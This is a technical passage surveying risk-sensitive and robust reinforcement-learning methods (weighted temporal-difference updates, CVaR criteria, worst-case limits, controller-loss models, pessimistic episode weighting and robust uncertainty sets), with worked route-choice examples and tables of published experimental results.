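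Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that the estimates converge for every κ strictly between −1 and 1 if the agent stores them in a table. Learning slows near the ends of that range. When the agent computes the values from a known model, the guaranteed rate of improvement is proportional to 1 − |κ|, so κ = 0.9 may take ten times as many rounds as κ = 0. A larger step size partly offsets the slowdown.

They also bound the cost of caution. Let G be the largest gap between the best average return and the best worst-case return. The policy for a given κ then gives up at most

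2κγG / (1 − γ)

This bound is weaker than it looks. The policy's average return never falls below the best worst-case return, so the loss in average return can't exceed G even without the bound. With γ = 0.9, the bound is tighter than G only if κ is below 0.056. A companion bound limits the loss of protection, but it weakens as the worst transition becomes rarer. The agent therefore needs a κ very close to 1 to guard against very rare events.

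Neuneier and Mihatsch's experiment used an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but becomes more likely to crash as it gets higher. At κ = 0.3, the investor was more reluctant to buy than a risk-neutral one, but behaved the same when already holding the stock. At κ = 0.8, the investor also became more reluctant to keep it, and at κ = 0.9 bought in only five situations. Neuneier and Mihatsch then simulated 10,000 runs from a state in which a crash was likely. The policies for κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 had fewer losses than the risk-neutral policy and almost the same gains. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an artificial market and a starting state that favored caution.

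The effect of the weighting builds up over longer tasks. On the trip with ten legs, each leg has a 1 per cent chance of a 10-minute delay, so the average delay for the whole trip is 1 minute. At κ = 0.9 the agent values the delay at 1.6 minutes per leg, or 16.1 minutes for the trip. If it applied the same weights to the total delay instead, the value would be 7.0 minutes. The weights also can't help if the danger doesn't show up in the reward, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank.

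### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases. One can compute it as

CVaR(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

where the best η is the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest. If the chance p of a delay is below α, the worst fraction on the short route contains all the delays and some quick trips, and its average time is 10 + 90p/α minutes. The driver switches to the long route when this exceeds 20, which happens when α is below 9p. For a delay of one in a thousand the switching point is α = 0.009, and for one in a million it is 0.000009. So α responds to probability in exact proportion.

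The drawback is that the criterion can raise any probability by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 1 per cent, a one-in-a-million disaster counts as at most one in ten thousand. That is enough for most purposes, but not for someone who wants to rule out the disaster altogether.

CVaR also ignores everything outside the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose two roads each have a 1 per cent chance of a 100-minute trip, but one normally takes 10 minutes and the other 90. At α = 1 per cent, both have a CVaR of 100 minutes. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's tutorial *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (2017) presents a criterion that avoids this by minimising the average loss subject to a limit on its CVaR. If the limit is 30 minutes at α = 1 per cent, the short route is allowed because its worst 1 per cent of trips average 19 minutes. The driver then takes it because it is faster on average.

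The tutorial also shows what a limit on risk can cost, using simulated traffic lights. Here the limit was on the variance of the delay, not its CVaR. Four learning algorithms, each with and without the limit, controlled the lights in 50 simulations. The figures are the number of road users who reached their destination, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Algorithm | Risk-neutral | With a limit on variance |
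|---|---|---|
| SPSA-G | 755 ± 317 | 622 ± 28 |
| SF-G | 832 ± 82 | 811 ± 37 |
| SPSA-N | 1,077 ± 250 | 942 ± 66 |
| SF-N | 1,014 ± 152 | 871 ± 62 |

The limit more than halved the spread in every case and lowered the average by 3 to 18 per cent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the algorithm. For SF-G, the limit raised arrivals in a run one standard deviation below average from 750 to 774. For SF-N, it lowered them from 861 to 809, so the cautious controller did worse even on moderately bad runs.

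### The trouble with averaging tails over time

The CVaR of a whole run cannot be calculated from the CVaRs of its steps. On the ten-leg trip, the worst 1 per cent of trips have an average delay of 14.4 minutes. But on any single leg, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are all delays, so an agent that applies CVaR leg by leg treats all ten legs as delayed. It plans for 100 minutes of delay, as the worst-case driver does. Applied this way, CVaR is no less restrictive here than the worst-case criterion, even though α is the same.

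To optimise the CVaR of the whole return, the agent can fix η, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, and repeat this for other values of η. Each of these problems is an ordinary decision process only if the state includes the running total of rewards, since the shortfall depends on it. This method therefore requires more states and an extra search over η.

The agent's behaviour can also look odd. Once it can no longer reach η, it becomes risk-neutral because every further loss counts equally. If it then recomputed its worst 1 per cent, it would choose a new η and might drop its original plan.

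Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, apply risk measures at each step. They prove that their risk-averse versions of temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, converge with probability one, and they test them on a complex transportation problem. A designer using this approach has to choose a much larger α for each step than they would for the whole trip. With α = 10 per cent on each leg, for instance, the agent plans for a total delay of 10 minutes.

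### A tail limit on safety costs

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applies CVaR to a safety cost and not to the reward. Its method, worst-case soft actor-critic, maximises the average return while keeping the average cost in the worst fraction α of runs below a limit. Despite its name, the method does not use Heger's criterion.

A limit on the average cost may not be enough, because individual runs can still exceed it. In a two-step example, each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the limit on the total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average total cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but its total cost is 2 in 81 per cent of runs.

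Measuring the tail from samples would be expensive, so the method trains one neural network to predict the mean cost and another to predict its variance. It then assumes that the cost is normally distributed, which gives

CVaR of the cost = mean + [φ(z)/α] × standard deviation

where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, and φ is its density. The factor on the standard deviation is 0.19 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. An adjustable multiplier, like those in other constrained methods, raises the penalty whenever this estimate exceeds the limit.

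In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for each step inside it and a limit of 15. Yang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested the final policies on 300 runs:

| Method | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
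| Tail limit, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Tail limit, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Tail limit, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

With a limit on the average, nearly all the cost fell in one run in ten, and those runs were far worse than with no limit. Only the strictest tail limit kept the cost in the worst tenth of runs below 15. Its return was 0.70 lower than with the average limit and 1.40 lower than with no limit. A random policy's return was −20.1, so even the larger loss is about 7 per cent of the gap between the random and unconstrained policies.

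The two milder tail limits were more cautious than necessary. At α = 0.5, the worst half of runs had an average cost of 3.6, less than a quarter of what the limit allowed. The normal approximation may partly explain this, because the costs were far from normally distributed. At α = 0.1, about nine runs in ten had zero cost. A normal distribution with the same mean and the same worst tenth would give more than 40 per cent of runs a negative cost, which is impossible. The ranking of returns is also irregular, since the limit at α = 0.9 beat the average limit on both cost and return. With only three seeds, luck in training could explain that.

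### A floor under the worst case

A designer who needs a firm guarantee can keep the worst case as a limit and maximise the average within it. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, solve

maximise over π the average return, subject to a worst return of at least −b

Suppose a new road takes 12 minutes nine times in ten and 28 minutes otherwise. The worst-case driver rejects it because 28 minutes is longer than the 20 minutes the other road takes. A driver with a limit of b = 30 minutes accepts it and saves 6.4 minutes on average. The criterion with a limit also breaks ties between policies with the same worst case.

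The savings can be much larger over several trips. Suppose the driver makes two trips with a total limit of 120 minutes. The best plan takes the short route first. If that trip is quick, 110 minutes remain, enough to risk the short route again. If it is delayed, 20 minutes remain, and the driver takes the long route, which rules out a second delay. This plan averages 20.19 minutes for both trips, only 0.01 minutes more than the risk-neutral driver's 20.18, while the worst-case driver takes 40.

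To follow such a plan, the agent must track how much of its allowance it has used, so its action depends on the total so far as well as the state. Coraluppi and Marcus regard this extra complexity as the main drawback. It gets much worse when the agent sees the state only indirectly, because the number of cases to consider can then multiply at every step. For discounted tasks without an end, they approximate the problem with a finite one and have to let the worst case exceed the limit slightly.

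The limit itself still does not depend on how likely an outcome is. With b = 30, the driver cannot use the original short route even if the probability of its delay is one in a billion. If a disaster is possible under every policy, no useful limit exists.

Coraluppi and Marcus argue that this criterion balances average and worst-case performance better than exponential utility does. They call a policy efficient if no other policy is at least as good in both respects. Their own criterion always gives an efficient policy. Exponential utility may not, as they show with three actions:

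| Action | Possible costs | Average cost | Worst cost | Exponential score at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, at even odds | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.01 in 98% of cases, 0.01 or 2.01 in 1% each | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.011 |
| 3 | always 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.020 |

The risk-neutral choice is action 1 and the worst-case choice is action 3. Exponential utility selects action 2, which is worse than action 1 both on average and in the worst case. The example shows that raising θ can make the worst case slightly worse, but it is less convincing as a criticism of choosing action 2, because comparing policies only by their average and worst outcomes ignores how often bad outcomes occur. Action 2 reduces the chance of a cost of about 2 from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, for an extra average cost of 0.01, and most cautious people would be happy with that.

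### Putting a number on loss of control

The attacker that Klima and colleagues add to Q-learning is one case of a more general method, in which the designer lists several possible controllers, each with a probability that may depend on the state. The value of the next state is then

V(s′) = Σ (probability that controller i is in charge) × (average of Q(s′, a) over the actions that controller i would choose)

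One controller is the agent itself. Another might be the attacker, who picks the worst action, or a broken motor that picks at random.

Modelling a random fault as an attacker can greatly exaggerate the expected loss. Suppose an agent next to a cliff has four actions, worth −10, −11, −12 and, for stepping off, −110. If an attacker takes over with probability 10 per cent and chooses the worst action, the position is worth −20. If a fault takes over equally often and chooses an action uniformly at random, the position is worth about −12.6. Compared with the −10 the agent would get without interference, the expected loss is 10 under the attacker model but only about 2.6 under the fault model, a nearly fourfold difference.

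Klima and colleagues trained their learners for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested them with attacks at a known probability between 0.1 and 20 per cent per step. In the grid with puddles, their version of Q-learning outperformed the ordinary methods across the whole range. In the cliff grid, it sometimes only matched Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that averages over its own exploratory actions. They also proved that if the assumed probability gradually falls to zero, the learner ends up with the ordinary risk-neutral values, so a designer can phase out the caution.

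The agent gives up protection against all other risks, because it still takes a plain average over chance events that don't involve its own actions, such as wind and traffic.

### Learning more from bad episodes

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, weight whole episodes according to how they rank. The agent collects a batch of 30 episodes, sorts them by total reward, and lets the poor ones count for more when it updates the policy. If p is the probability of a return at or below some level, the method replaces it with

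w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This η is a measure of pessimism, unrelated to the one in the formula for CVaR. At η = 0.5, an episode at the 5th percentile has about five times the weight of one at the 95th.

On the short route, η = 0.5 raises the probability of delay from 0.1 to about 0.48 per cent. This makes the route's expected time 10.4 minutes, so the driver stays on it. The driver would switch at η = 1.87, or at 3.53 if the delay had a probability of one in a million. In practice, the batch size limits the method further. A delay with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about 3 per cent of batches of 30, and the method cannot give extra weight to a delay that is not in the batch.

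Markowitz and colleagues tested two simulated robots on three tasks each in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with obstacles, using five random seeds. They first gave every adverse event a fixed penalty. With η = 0.5, the pessimistic agents earned more total reward and had lower safety costs than two standard risk-neutral methods in five of the six tasks, and with η = 0.25 they did so in the sixth. Markowitz and colleagues then limited the average cost to half that of an agent trained without the penalties. The pessimistic agents earned more reward than the alternatives at the same cost in all six tasks.

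The risk-neutral agents had not found the best policies, so caution did not reduce the average here. Markowitz and colleagues give two reasons. Pessimistic weights keep the policy more random, so the agent explores for longer, and they direct learning towards the situations it handles worst. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, since one rival method explored more and still earned less. Higher values of η brought the agents to the cost limit sooner but eventually reduced the reward. The method also made training 13 to 16 per cent slower.

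### When not every estimate is wrong at once

Robust decision processes need different remedies because their pessimism is about the model. Suppose records suggest a 1 per cent chance of a delay on each of the ten legs, but the true chance on any leg could be as high as 20 per cent. A rectangular uncertainty set allows the chance to be 20 per cent on every leg at once, which gives an average delay of 20 minutes. The driver would accept a 10-minute detour to avoid it.

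One remedy is to limit the number of estimates that may be wrong. If at most two legs can have the higher figure, the worst average delay is 4.8 minutes, and the driver declines the detour. That remains the right decision even if four legs turn out to be wrong, but not if five do. The agent can compute the values by keeping count of how many deviations nature has left:

V(s, k) = max over a of min{ value of a under the estimated probabilities, with k deviations left; value of a under the worst probabilities in the set, with k − 1 left }

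When k is zero, only the estimated probabilities remain. The calculation needs k + 1 copies of every state.

A designer can choose k based on the quality of the data. If each range contains the true figure with 95 per cent confidence and the errors are independent, three or more of the ten ranges will be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation does not hold if the errors share a cause. For example, if all the records come from summer, every estimate may be wrong in winter.

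If the designer knows how errors are related, a coupled uncertainty set can exclude impossible combinations, such as the cyclist facing a headwind in both directions when the wind is steady. But if that knowledge is wrong, the cyclist loses protection. For example, if the wind turns at midday, the cyclist may ride into it both ways and take 40 minutes after all.

Planning is also harder without the simple Bellman equation, and the general problem is NP-hard. The agent may need to remember what it has seen, because a morning headwind reveals which model is true. With only a few models, the problem can still be manageable, since one can evaluate each candidate policy under every model.

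The mildest remedy is to maximise the average return over the plausible models instead of the return under the worst one. The designer weights each model by its probability and updates these probabilities from the data. Suppose the driver starts by treating every chance of delay between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. After n quick trips and no delays, the average chance of delay is 1/(n + 2). The driver prefers the short route after 8 quick trips, whereas the driver who used a 95 per cent upper bound needed 26.

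An intermediate choice is to average over the worst fraction of models, which is CVaR applied to parameter uncertainty. The driver needs 14 quick trips when the average covers the worst half of the models, and 27 when it covers the worst tenth. Averaging over models doesn't guarantee performance under any one of them, and with little data the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities. In a long task, the agent also learns which model is true, so the best plan has to track its changing beliefs.

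### What each remedy needs

When the agent learns from experience alone, weighted surprises, CVaR and pessimistic weighting of episodes protect it only from dangers it has already met, as does Q̂-learning. The designer has to specify any other dangers, as a possible outcome, an uncertainty set or a chance of losing control.

| Remedy | What the designer must specify | What must be known or recorded | Cause of excessive caution that it removes |
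|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting surprises by 1 − κ and 1 + κ | κ | Observed steps | Ignoring probability; lasting damage from a faulty reading |
| CVaR of the whole return | α | A model or many complete runs, and the running total | Ignoring probability; planning for bad luck at every step |
| Average return with a limit on the worst case | The limit | Possible outcomes, their probabilities and the running total | Paying any price to improve the worst case; ties |
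| Probability of losing control | That probability, and how the attacker or fault behaves | Observed steps | Treating every action as if an opponent might spoil it |
| Pessimistic weighting of episodes | η | Many complete episodes | Ignoring probability |
| Limited number of wrong estimates | The number, and a range for each estimate | An estimated model and a count of deviations | Assuming that every estimate is wrong at once |
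| Coupled uncertainty set | Which errors go together | A joint set of models | Combining errors that can't occur together |
| Averaging over models | A starting probability for each model | Data to update these probabilities | Planning for the worst plausible model |
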